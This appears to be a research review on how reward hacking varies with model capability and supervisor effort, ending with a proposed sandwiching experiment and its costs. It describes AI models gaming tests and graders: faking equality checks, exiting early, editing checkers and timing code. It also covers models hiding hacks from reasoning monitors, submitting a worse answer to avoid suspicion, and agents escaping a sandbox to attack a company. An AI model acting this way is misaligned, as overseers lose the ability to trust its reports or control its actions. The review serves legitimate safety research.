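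Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as the strong one and nearly four times as many scientific criteria. During training, it gave about seven times as many incorrect credits overall. The two counts use slightly different rules for the panel's verdict, but they suggest that a comparison before training understates the benefit of a better judge. The strong judge also produced better results on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained by the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained by the strong judge kept nearly all of its improvement.

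To test the effect of capability, Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At both sizes and the original one, the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so larger policies gained unearned credit about as often as smaller ones.

Other results from the same runs favor the larger policies. All three policies reached similar rewards from the weak judge, but the larger ones scored higher with the panel, so their final gap between reward and panel score was smaller. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy, at step 200 for the middle one, and at the last checkpoint, step 400, for the largest. With one run per size, these differences in timing could be due to chance. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't vary the policy's size under the strong judge, so the study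 can't show whether a better judge helps larger policies more or less than smaller ones.

An accurate judge can still reward worse answers if its rubric is bad. Panel members who used the rubric preferred the medical answers of the policy trained under the strong judge on 86% of questions, but when they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little went to penalizing errors or padding. Answers grew to 2.8 times their original length and contained more false claims. Overall quality in medicine still fell less under the strong judge than under the weak one, by 0.95 points compared with 2.26 on a seven-point scale.

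### Image questions with policies of 2 to 32 billion parameters

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* that larger policies hacked less. They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward checked only whether the policy refused when it should. A second also rewarded words that matched a reference answer, and a third added points for naming things in the picture. A much larger model from the same family, with 235 billion parameters, judged which answers were hacks, such as a stock refusal of a harmless question. The table gives the share of all answers that this judge counted as hacks.

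| Policy (parameters) | Refusal check only | With reference answer | With reference answer and picture keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Under the simplest reward, policies made nearly all of their improvement by 8 billion parameters. The test had 320 questions, so the two largest policies differed by two or three answers. The reward mattered at every size. The 4-billion-parameter policy with the reference answer hacked slightly less than a policy eight times larger without it.

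The points in the simplest reward suggest why size helped. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it cost 3, while refusing a harmless question cost 1.5 and answering it earned 1.5. If a policy thinks a question is risky with probability p, refusing has the higher expected reward when

3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p), or p > 1/3.

A policy that can't tell the two kinds apart should therefore refuse many harmless questions. A larger policy that recognizes a harmless picture can earn the full 1.5 points by answering, so greater capability probably removes much of the reason to hack here.

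A stress test by Yao and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and deducted a point for most other answers, whatever the picture showed, so skill at the task could no longer earn the reward. For policies of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and between 67% and 68% with RLOO, a related algorithm. With a third algorithm, DAPO, it fell with size from 67% to 46%. A trend with size can therefore depend on the training algorithm as well as the reward.

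Low hacking rates also didn't mean that training had improved the answers. Under the simplest reward, the judge scored 54.9% of the largest policy's answers below the policy's answers from before reinforcement learning, but classed only 18.3% as hacks, so at least a third of the answers got worse without counting as hacks. With the reference answer, average quality improved at every policy size, but 26.4% of the largest policy's answers still got worse.

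The picture keywords increased hacking at all four model sizes, because a policy could earn the points by naming objects without using them in its answer. On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues had a model check whether answers matched the picture, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the different result to the more reliable check, but the tasks also differed.

### Coding tests that the smallest model could not exploit

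In programming, however, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* that larger models hacked more. They rewarded Qwen2.5 models for passing an incomplete set of tests that left three loopholes open. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before a test could fail, or add a file that changes how the tests run. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests and below 10% on the full set. After the same amount of training, hacks made up 8% of solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion.

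Exploiting these loopholes requires some knowledge of programming, and the smallest model may not have had enough. When Beigi and colleagues showed the trained models a fixed set of hacks, the smallest clearly assessed the solution, predicted whether it would pass the tests and explained the loophole in only 10% of cases, compared with 62% and 78% for the two larger models.

Three model sizes are weak evidence for the threshold-like pattern that Beigi and colleagues describe. Percentages tend to change less near zero, so log-odds give a fairer comparison. The log-odds rose by about 1.1 per doubling of size between the first two models and by about 0.7 per doubling between the second and third. A smooth S-shaped curve would fit the three points about as well as a sudden jump.

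Whether a model learns to cheat also depends on things other than its size. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks it in another, and let them edit both. Of eight models trained directly on the checker's result, only two learned to cheat, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The researchers then trained the other models on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating, before applying reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters came to cheat on most problems, while models with 3 and 4 billion stayed below 20%. But Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, hardly cheated.

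The smaller models' resistance also depended on the share of cheating examples they had seen. When Khalifa and colleagues raised that share to between 5% and 20%, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters cheated about 80% of the time. Someone who tested only the original, lower share would have attributed the model's resistance to its small size.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how hard the exploit is compared with the task. Even the smallest image model could refuse a question, so extra capability mainly helped with the honest task. Faking equality in a programming test takes knowledge that the smallest coding model seems to have lacked. Larger coding models could use the exploit, and the honest task was still hard enough to make it worth using. In rubric-based training, policies of every size could add material that sounded relevant.

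Making an exploit harder may only delay hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) varied how many steps of reasoning a policy needed to use a planted loophole. Policies took longer to exploit the harder versions, but eventually earned nearly the full reward in every case. A small model that looks safe after a short run may therefore still learn to hack with more training.

Models that have already finished training also tend to exploit shortcuts more often when tasks are harder. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in puzzles and made the puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses at a hidden word. Most of the five released models they tested then used the shortcuts more often. Since developers give more capable models harder work, results on fixed tasks may understate how often those models game in practice.

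The studies also divide by different totals. Yao and colleagues count hacks among all answers, a share that can fall just because the policy makes fewer mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues count false credits among new credits, and Wang's fooled fraction is a share of wrong answers only. When a study reports only one of these measures, readers can't tell whether its results conflict with those of a study that uses another. Reporting the policy's accuracy alongside the two error rates that Gupta and Joshi recommend would make the results easier to compare.

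The results also depend on what the researchers hold constant. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL distance, while Beigi and colleagues gave each model the same training budget. A larger model may change more in the same number of steps, so comparing models at equal budgets may mix capability with optimization pressure. The training recipe can also have a large effect. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that ordering the practice problems in certain ways let a model train almost twice as long before half of its answers were hacks.

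Random variation between runs is another problem, especially for finding thresholds. Deng and colleagues made 325 training runs on programming problems and found that onset varied substantially even when they repeated the same recipe. The median onset of five runs differed from the median of five more by about 24% on average. Most of the language-model studies compare only three or four sizes, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each size only once. The flat result from Mahmoud and colleagues makes a large jump between 7 and 32 billion parameters unlikely under that judge, but it can't rule out a jump at the next size up.

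## Gaming rates in released models and what they can show

The largest policies trained in those experiments had 32 billion parameters. For evidence about the most capable models, we have to look at how often released models cheat on the tasks that evaluators give them. Evaluators don't train the models, so their tests measure a tendency to cheat that the model already has and can't show a policy adapting to a supervisor. Outsiders also rarely know how good the supervisor was during training or how much optimization pressure the developer applied.

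### Research and programming tasks in 2025

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were hacking its tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30% of runs, according to Roth and colleagues. But METR's assessment before o3's release found reward hacking attempts in only 1% to 2% of runs across RE-Bench and HCAST, a benchmark of more general tasks. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) quotes this lower figure.

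The mix of tasks could account for most of the difference. In an invented example, if 50 of 1,000 runs were on RE-Bench, and o3 hacked 30% of those and none of the others, the combined rate would be 1.5%. METR may also have changed what it counted. A single cheating rate for a model means little unless the reader knows which tasks it was measured on.

RE-Bench gave o3 unusually good opportunities to game its score. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and o3 could read the scoring code, which ran a reference solution and then timed o3's program. In one attempt, o3 copied the reference solution's output instead of computing its own, and called this a "cheating route" in a comment. It later tampered with the time measurement, which let it choose its own score.

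Finding such tricks usually means reading through what the model did, but *ImpossibleBench* (October 2025) avoids this. As Roth and colleagues describe it, it takes problems from two programming benchmarks and changes the tests so that no honest solution can pass. For example, a task might ask for a function that adds numbers but include a test that requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. An agent that passes must have ignored the instructions or edited the tests, so nobody has to judge its intentions. However, it measures only how often models cheat when honest work can't succeed. Its rates shouldn't be compared with METR's, because o3 could have done the RE-Bench task honestly.

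### Planted shortcuts

Roth and colleagues made cheating detectable on tasks that models can also do honestly. In their *Hack-Verifiable TextArena*, released in May 2026, a model plays text games with access to a simulated file system. They hid the solution in one of the files or left a bug in the game's source code. In Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the bug let the model put a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's instructions or add to them. A program recorded every use of these shortcuts.

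Their experiment on difficulty tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most hacked more as the puzzles got harder. Each model played only ten games per puzzle at each level. Telling the models to follow the rules reduced hacking in all five, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further but didn't eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini even hacked less.

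Opening a file doesn't prove an intention to cheat. The basic instructions gave the rules of the game but didn't mention the files, and Roth and colleagues concede that a model might open one out of curiosity. But in a series of word games with a continuous memory, models that had hacked once almost always did so again, which curiosity doesn't easily explain. Some models also acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them.

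Games differ greatly from the work most people give these models. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapted the method to realistic coding and command-line tasks, partly to test whether instructions also deter hacks that the instruction writer didn't anticipate.

### How difficulty can pass for capability

Because models cheat more on harder tasks, a change in difficulty can look like an effect of capability. Suppose two models both cheat on 5% of the tasks they can solve and 40% of those they can't. The older model can solve half of a benchmark, so it cheats on 22.5% of the tasks. The newer one can solve 90% and cheats on only 8.5%, which makes it look more honest.

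The evaluator then switches to a harder benchmark because the old one has become too easy. The newer model can solve only 30% of the new tasks and cheats on 29.5%. Compared with the older model's 22.5%, this would suggest that more capable models cheat more. Both this conclusion and the earlier one would be wrong, because the underlying tendency to cheat never changed. A fairer comparison would test the models on tasks they can solve honestly at the same rate.

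Roth and colleagues found that models hacked less when the shortcut was harder to use. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the solution's location. At the hardest, the researchers had encrypted the solution and hidden the key elsewhere. More capable models might therefore hack either more or less, since they are better at finding the key and also at doing the task without cheating.

Roth and colleagues also tested 12 models on a wider set of 21 games. Average hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The correlation between hack rate and capability, measured as the share of games won without hacking, is 0.33. Without Gemma 4, by far the weakest player, it drops to 0.08, so the results show no clear relation between capability and hacking. The capability measure is also imperfect, because a model that hacks games it would have lost has fewer losses among its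 unhacked games.

The closest comparison of model sizes is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, which had average hack rates of 8.5% and 10.0%. Most of the difference comes from the planted bugs, which the larger model exploited in 7 of its 25 series of games (28%) and the smaller one in 10 of 25 (40%).

A model's rate for one shortcut is also a poor predictor of its rate for another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of series but altered them in only 5.7%. OpenAI's o3 looked up hidden solutions in 29.1% of series but never touched its opponent's instructions.

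### The low rates of late 2026

In 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its standard agent set-up. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests.

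OpenAI's newest models do far better in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. The tracker gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a task to free up space in shared file storage. An agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The table shows 9 of the 20 models tested.

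| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance, but smaller differences are less certain. For example, the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, because there are only 25, and a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

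Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5 on the same test, which is better evidence of a decline than a comparison between different tests. The drop from METR's record for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol is larger but harder to interpret, because METR's tasks may have offered more opportunities to cheat.

The rates also don't measure severity. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. In a cheating rate, an incident like this would count no more than a wrongly deleted file.

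### Whether the models became more honest

The simplest explanation for the lower rates is that developers trained their models not to cheat, and the training worked. Developers have strong commercial reasons for this, because a coding agent that fakes its test results is not much use. But the models may instead have become better at doing what they expect a supervisor to reward. Test scenarios about cheating make it fairly obvious that honesty is the desired behavior, so a model that does what it expects to be rewarded would behave well in them even if it cheated elsewhere.

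Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research devised a way to tell these possibilities apart. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by the *grader*, their word for an automated supervisor. A model can reward hack without being reward-seeking, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behavior.

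To measure reward-seeking, they changed a model's beliefs about the grader and observed whether its behavior followed. They didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may suspect a test. Instead they trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain feature f and another authority, such as the users, that wants the opposite. A second copy of the model learned from documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

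gap = (share of outputs with f when the grader wants f) − (share with f when the other authority wants f).

In the first tests, the feature f was a harmless choice of programming style, such as which of two ways to build a list. If the first copy used the feature in 90% of programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 70 points in the grader's favor. The test needs an opposing authority because, in early trials with only one authority, models tended to assume that others shared that authority's preference, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please the users.

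Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known habits. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each copy favored. The average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for a version of the same model that others had trained to reward-hack, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, that a hacking version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less.

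They then applied the method to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader rose during training, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others. Its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

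| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in broken promises between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. An evaluator who tested only models that believed honesty was rewarded (right-hand column) would see broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and might conclude that training had made the model more honest. But the same training more than doubled the rate of broken promises under the opposite belief.

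The late model's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Both sets made the early model more honest, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. Comparing the rates under the two beliefs is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

The study shows that a low cheating rate can come from reward-seeking. But we can't conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats rarely only because it expects a supervisor to disapprove, because the o3 versions came from an older model and had no safety training, and such training might remove the tendency. In one example from the study, GPT-5.5 recognized a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. The researchers picked that example by hand, so it doesn't indicate how common such behavior is.

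Applying the method to released models could help decide between the explanations. If training against cheating has really worked, a model should stay honest even after documents have convinced it that the grader rewards cheating, whereas a reward-seeking model would start to cheat.

### Hacks that nobody detects

The rates could also have fallen because evaluators miss more of the hacks. Let h be the share of runs in which a model hacks, d the share of those hacks that the evaluator detects, and f the share of honest runs that the evaluator wrongly flags. Then

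observed rate = h × d + (1 − h) × f.

Suppose two models both hack in 10% of runs and the false-alarm rate f is zero. If the evaluator detects 80% of the first model's hacks but only 20% of the second's subtler ones, their observed rates are 8% and 2%, even though they hack equally often. False alarms matter most when hacking is rare. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, a model that never hacks would have an observed rate of 1%, slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's.

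Several incidents suggest that evaluators can't rely on detecting gaming. Sakana AI built an agent to speed up programs for graphics processors, and one of the agent's programs got the right answer by reading it from memory that the reference program had just used. The company missed this, and outside researchers found it after the release. Højmark and colleagues cite another case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An evaluator who looked only for implausibly high scores would have missed this.

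Training against detected hacks could make this problem worse. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes an OpenAI experiment that penalized a model for hacks a monitor noticed in its reasoning. The model stopped mentioning its hacks but hacked only slightly less often. The post proposes a test with two evaluators, one more capable than the other. Researchers would penalize only the hacks both can detect, then check whether the hacks only the stronger one can detect also disappear or become subtler.

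Evaluators have tried to find out how much cheating they miss. In October 2025, METR acknowledged that it had been using language models to look for cheating without reliable labels to check them against, and it published a set of manually reviewed transcripts to provide such labels. Manual review can reveal hacks that the models missed, but hacks that the reviewers also miss stay undetected.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways to detect cheating on programming tasks that agents could easily game. A language model was very good at spotting clear cases, and adding hidden tests helped only a little. This result is reassuring about blatant cheating, but less so about the subtle hacks that a more capable model might use.

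Tests with planted shortcuts detect only the use of those shortcuts. A model that avoids a suspicious file labeled as the solution but exploits a bug nobody knew about would get a perfect score for honesty.

If false alarms are rare, the observed rate is a lower limit on the true rate, so high observed rates are more informative than low ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash almost certainly cheats often in Gray Swan's scenarios, but we can be less sure that GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever cheats.

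### Why the rates don't give a scaling relation

Even with perfect detection, cheating rates in released models wouldn't show how hacking changes with capability. Between releases, a developer may change the model's size, the amount of reinforcement learning, the quality of the supervisor and the training against cheating, and the cheating rate reflects all of these changes. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 10 points lower than Claude Opus 5's. Greater capability could have caused the whole drop, or it could have raised the rate by 5 points while better safeguards lowered it by 15.

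Comparing more models doesn't necessarily isolate the effect of capability. If newer models are usually both more capable and better trained against cheating, cheating would fall as capability rises even if capability had no effect. Models from different companies differ in more ways, and developers often don't publish a model's size or the details of its training. The controlled experiments on size avoid much of this problem by keeping the reward and training method fixed, but they use much smaller models.

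Answering Steinhardt's question also requires varying the quality of the supervisor. Gray Swan and Roth and colleagues applied the same checks to every model, so their results allow a fair comparison of models but not of supervisors. A developer could learn from these results which model cheats least in those tests, but not whether doubling its supervision budget would have let it train a much more capable model without more cheating.

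## An experiment that would measure the relation

To answer Steinhardt's question, researchers would have to vary the supervisor's effort and the policy's capability in the same experiment while holding optimization pressure fixed. Wang's crossed design comes closest so far, but its supervisors are language models and its policies are small. A larger version could use human supervisors given 1 to 30 minutes per answer, and policies spanning an almost twentyfold range in size.

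### A task that careful people can judge

The experiment needs a task that rushed people often misjudge and careful people usually judge correctly. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to find one, called *sandwiching*, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a model that is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. For medical advice, the groups might be laypeople and doctors. The less capable group then tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help. In the discussion below the post, Cotra agreed that training should completely exclude the experts and any data they had produced.

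*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a procedure in which the experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the others did. Their judgments therefore provide a gold standard that is not used in training.

A time limit can create the weaker group. One commenter on Cotra's post suggested giving people who could solve the task too little time to do it. Bowman and colleagues did this with questions on stories of about 5,000 words, giving participants 5 minutes when the stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The questions already had agreed answers, so the experiment didn't need experts. Talking to an AI assistant raised participants' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across this task and a set of specialized exam questions. The study shows that suitable tasks exist, but it doesn't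 measure hacking because the assistant didn't learn from the participants.

However, a time limit doesn't guarantee that a supervisor is weak. In each group of five participants, one person scored far higher without the assistant than the other four did, with 84% against an average of 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues left both people out of the results. In a larger experiment, researchers should recruit at least 20 people per time limit, so that one unusual reader can't change the result much, and set the rules for excluding people in advance.

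Sandwiching stops working once a model is better than every available expert. Cotra hopes that methods that work for people at several skill levels will still work slightly above the highest of those levels, but a sandwiching experiment can't test this directly.

### Three time limits and four policies

Suppose supervisors have 1, 5 or 30 minutes to judge an answer about a long story. One minute allows a glance, 5 minutes a search for the relevant passage, and 30 minutes a full reading. Researchers would assign people to the limits at random so that the groups differ in effort, not skill. Each person should keep the same limit throughout, because people who have learned to hurry may keep hurrying when given more time. Researchers should also record how long people spend on each answer.

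People can't score every answer during training, because even a small run needs about 10,000 scores, which would take 5,000 hours at 30 minutes each. Each group would instead judge the same 5,000 answers, and researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's verdicts, keeping everything else the same. The answers should come in equal numbers from every starting policy, so that no policy's style is unfamiliar to the reward models.

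The reward models will also add errors. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes the reward model's failures to generalize from errors in human judgment, which it suggests modeling as a lack of time or information. To tell these apart, people from each group would also judge the trained policies' answers under their group's usual limit, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study did. If a reward model accepts a wrong answer that one-minute readers reject, the error comes from the reward model.

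The policies would be four models from one family, for example with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each policy would receive the whole story, which avoids the fault Chandna and colleagues found in the earlier human study. Training each policy against each of the three reward models, with three runs per pairing, takes 36 runs. The training recipe should be the same in every run, because it also affects hacking. Deng and colleagues found that hacking could start earlier when the policy generated more answers per problem.

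The choice of problems is more difficult. The same problems are easier for a larger policy, and that alone may make it less likely to learn hacks. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, policies learned tricks only on hard problems. The study compared 12 pairs of runs that were alike except that one used a set of hard problems and the other a set of easy ones. In 7 pairs, hacking appeared only on the hard problems, and in none did it appear only on the easy ones. The two sets also drew on different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Difficulty could matter because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. In a group of eight, if the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

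√[7(1 − q) / 8q].

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%. A trick that earns the reward is therefore reinforced more strongly when few other answers earn it. Using the same problems for every policy isolates the effect of capability, but matching the difficulty to each policy is closer to what developers do. A reasonable compromise is to use the same problems in the 36 main runs and repeat the largest policy's nine runs on harder problems.

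Developers with a fixed budget must also choose between fewer careful judgments and more hasty ones. For the price of 5,000 five-minute judgments, they could buy 25,000 one-minute judgments. Adding a reward model trained on the larger set to the experiment would show which is the better use of the money. If the hasty supervisors' errors are mostly random, the larger set should average them out, but it can't correct a mistake that nearly all the supervisors make.

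### Equal optimization pressure

To keep optimization pressure equal, researchers should save many checkpoints from each run and compare those closest to fixed KL distances, such as 5, 10 and 20 nats, rather than those saved after the same number of steps. Hacking began between 5 and 16 nats in two of Wang's pairings, so a range of 5 to 20 nats would probably include the onset in at least some runs.

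Experimenters should measure KL the same way from the first run. Wang's first eight runs recorded it only for answers in which the policy always picked the most likely word. In those runs, the apparent effect of policy size depended on whether policies were compared at equal training steps or equal KL. Comparing at equal KL is also imperfect, since a long answer can accumulate more KL than a short one. Reporting the results by training step as well would show whether the conclusion depends on using KL.

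### Three further checks

Another 12 runs, three for each policy, would use the known answers as the reward. These gold-reward runs would show whether the policy can learn the task under this recipe, and how much the false positive rate rises just because a better policy makes subtler mistakes. Suppose the one-minute group accepts 30% of wrong answers before training. If it accepts 70% after the policy trains on the group's verdicts, but 40% after the policy trains on the known answers, then hacking accounts for about 30 points of the 40-point rise.

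A stronger supervisor would then check what a weaker one had approved. Before training, the one-minute readers might accept 30 of 100 wrong answers, and the thirty-minute readers might catch 24 of those 30. After training, the one-minute readers might accept 70, and the thirty-minute readers might catch only 14 of them. The thirty-minute readers' catch rate would have fallen from 80% to 20%. This directly tests Steinhardt's supposition that a more careful person would still catch the bad outputs. The checkers must also see correct answers, or they will learn to reject everything. For mathematics, a model can do this check cheaply. In the Gemma-policy runs in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a separate Qwen3 model that solved each problem itself accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers.

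Finally, half of the people who judge the trained policies' answers should be new judges whose verdicts weren't used in training. If the answers fool both groups equally often, the policy has learned to exploit mistakes that hurried readers make in general. If they fool mainly the original judges, the policy has learned to exploit those judges' particular habits, and replacing the supervisors from time to time might help.

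### An illustrative formula

Suppose the results followed a simple curve:

logit(H) = a + b log C − g log T + k log(KL).

This is only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a law. H is the hacking rate, taken here as the share of wrong answers that the supervisor accepts after training. C is the policy's capability and T is the supervisor's time per answer. The logit, ln[H / (1 − H)], keeps H between 0 and 1. The coefficients b, g and k describe how strongly hacking responds to capability, time and optimization pressure, and a sets the overall level. The fooled fraction would be a poor choice for H because it can be zero or negative, and the logit is undefined for those values.

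If capability rises while KL stays fixed, H stays the same only if the change in g log T equals the change in b log C. Time must therefore grow in proportion to

C^(b/g).

If b/g is 0.5, a model 100 times as capable needs 10 times as much of the supervisor's time, so one minute per answer becomes ten. If b/g is 2, it needs 10,000 times as much, so one minute becomes 167 hours, or about four working weeks. The exponent b/g is the inverse of the returns to better supervision when effort and capability are both measured on a logarithmic scale.

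As an example of how the data would give an exponent, suppose that a tenfold rise in capability raises H from 20% to 30%, and a tenfold rise in time lowers it from 20% to 10%. The logit rises by 0.54 in the first case and falls by 0.81 in the second. The exponent is then 0.54/0.81, or about 0.66, and a model 100 times as capable needs about 21 times as much time.

An estimate of the exponent has to be precise to be useful. If the best estimate were 1 and the plausible range ran from 0.5 to 2, a hundredfold rise in capability could multiply the time needed by anything from 10 to 10,000. The exponent also depends on how researchers measure capability. If a hundredfold increase in training computation goes with a tenfold increase in parameters, an exponent of 0.5 for computation is equivalent to an exponent of 1 for parameters.

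Wang's two policies suggest that b could be close to zero, and then supervisors would need hardly any extra time. But g could also be close to zero, because a policy may learn to make only the mistakes that a more careful supervisor still misses. The exponent would then be very large, and paying supervisors to spend more time would be a waste of money.

### How the formula could break

The formula assumes that ten times as much time helps equally with every policy. Suppose instead that time helps less as policies become more capable. Let c and t be the base-10 logarithms of capability and time, relative to the smallest policy and a one-minute supervisor, and add an interaction term:

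logit(H) = a + bc − gt + mct + k log(KL).

The effect of time is now g − mc, and keeping hacking constant requires t = bc / (g − mc). The table compares the two versions for b = 0.5 and g = 1, with m = 0.25 in the version with an interaction.

| Rise in capability | Time needed, no interaction | Time needed, with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 100 times |
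| 1,000 times | 32 times | 1 million times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | No amount is enough |

An experiment could easily fail to distinguish the two versions over the first tenfold rise. The largest of the four policies proposed here is only 19 times the size of the smallest, so any claim about models 100 times as capable would be an extrapolation.

A threshold in capability, like those Pan and colleagues found in their simulations, would be even harder to foresee. Researchers should therefore leave the largest policy out when they fit the curve, then test whether the curve predicts its results. A failed prediction would be a warning, although a successful one wouldn't rule out a threshold at larger sizes. Time can have thresholds too. If the error in an answer is clear only to someone who has read the whole story, increasing the time limit from 1 minute to 5 may help little, while increasing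 it from 5 to 30 may help a lot. With three time limits, researchers could see that the line bends but couldn't locate the threshold.

### What the experiment would cost

Most of the cost is people's time. The table uses an average of 10 minutes for checks under the three limits, because some people will finish early.

| Work | Judgments | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels, one-minute limit | 5,000 | 1 | 83 |
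| Training labels, five-minute limit | 5,000 | 5 | 417 |
| Training labels, thirty-minute limit | 5,000 | 30 | 2,500 |
| Checking 200 answers at 3 checkpoints in 36 runs | 21,600 | 10 | 3,600 |
| Checking 200 answers from each of the 4 starting policies and 12 finished gold-reward runs, under all three limits | 9,600 | 10 | 1,600 |
| Careful second check of 50 approved answers in each of 24 runs | 1,200 | 30 | 600 |
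| Total | 47,400 | | 8,800 |

At Wen and colleagues' rates of $1.50 or $3 for a three-minute judgment, or $30 to $60 an hour, the judgments would cost between about $260,000 and $530,000. That is within the $1 million limit of the grant program Steinhardt wrote for. Specialists such as lawyers or doctors would cost more.

Computing would probably cost much less. Deng and colleagues' average run with a 4-billion-parameter policy took about 49 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. If the time grows in proportion to a policy's size, the 48 runs would take about 7,600 chip-hours, or about $15,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The labor of running the experiment may also be cheap, since an AI agent wrote the code, launched the runs and calculated the statistics in Wang's study.

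### What differences it could detect

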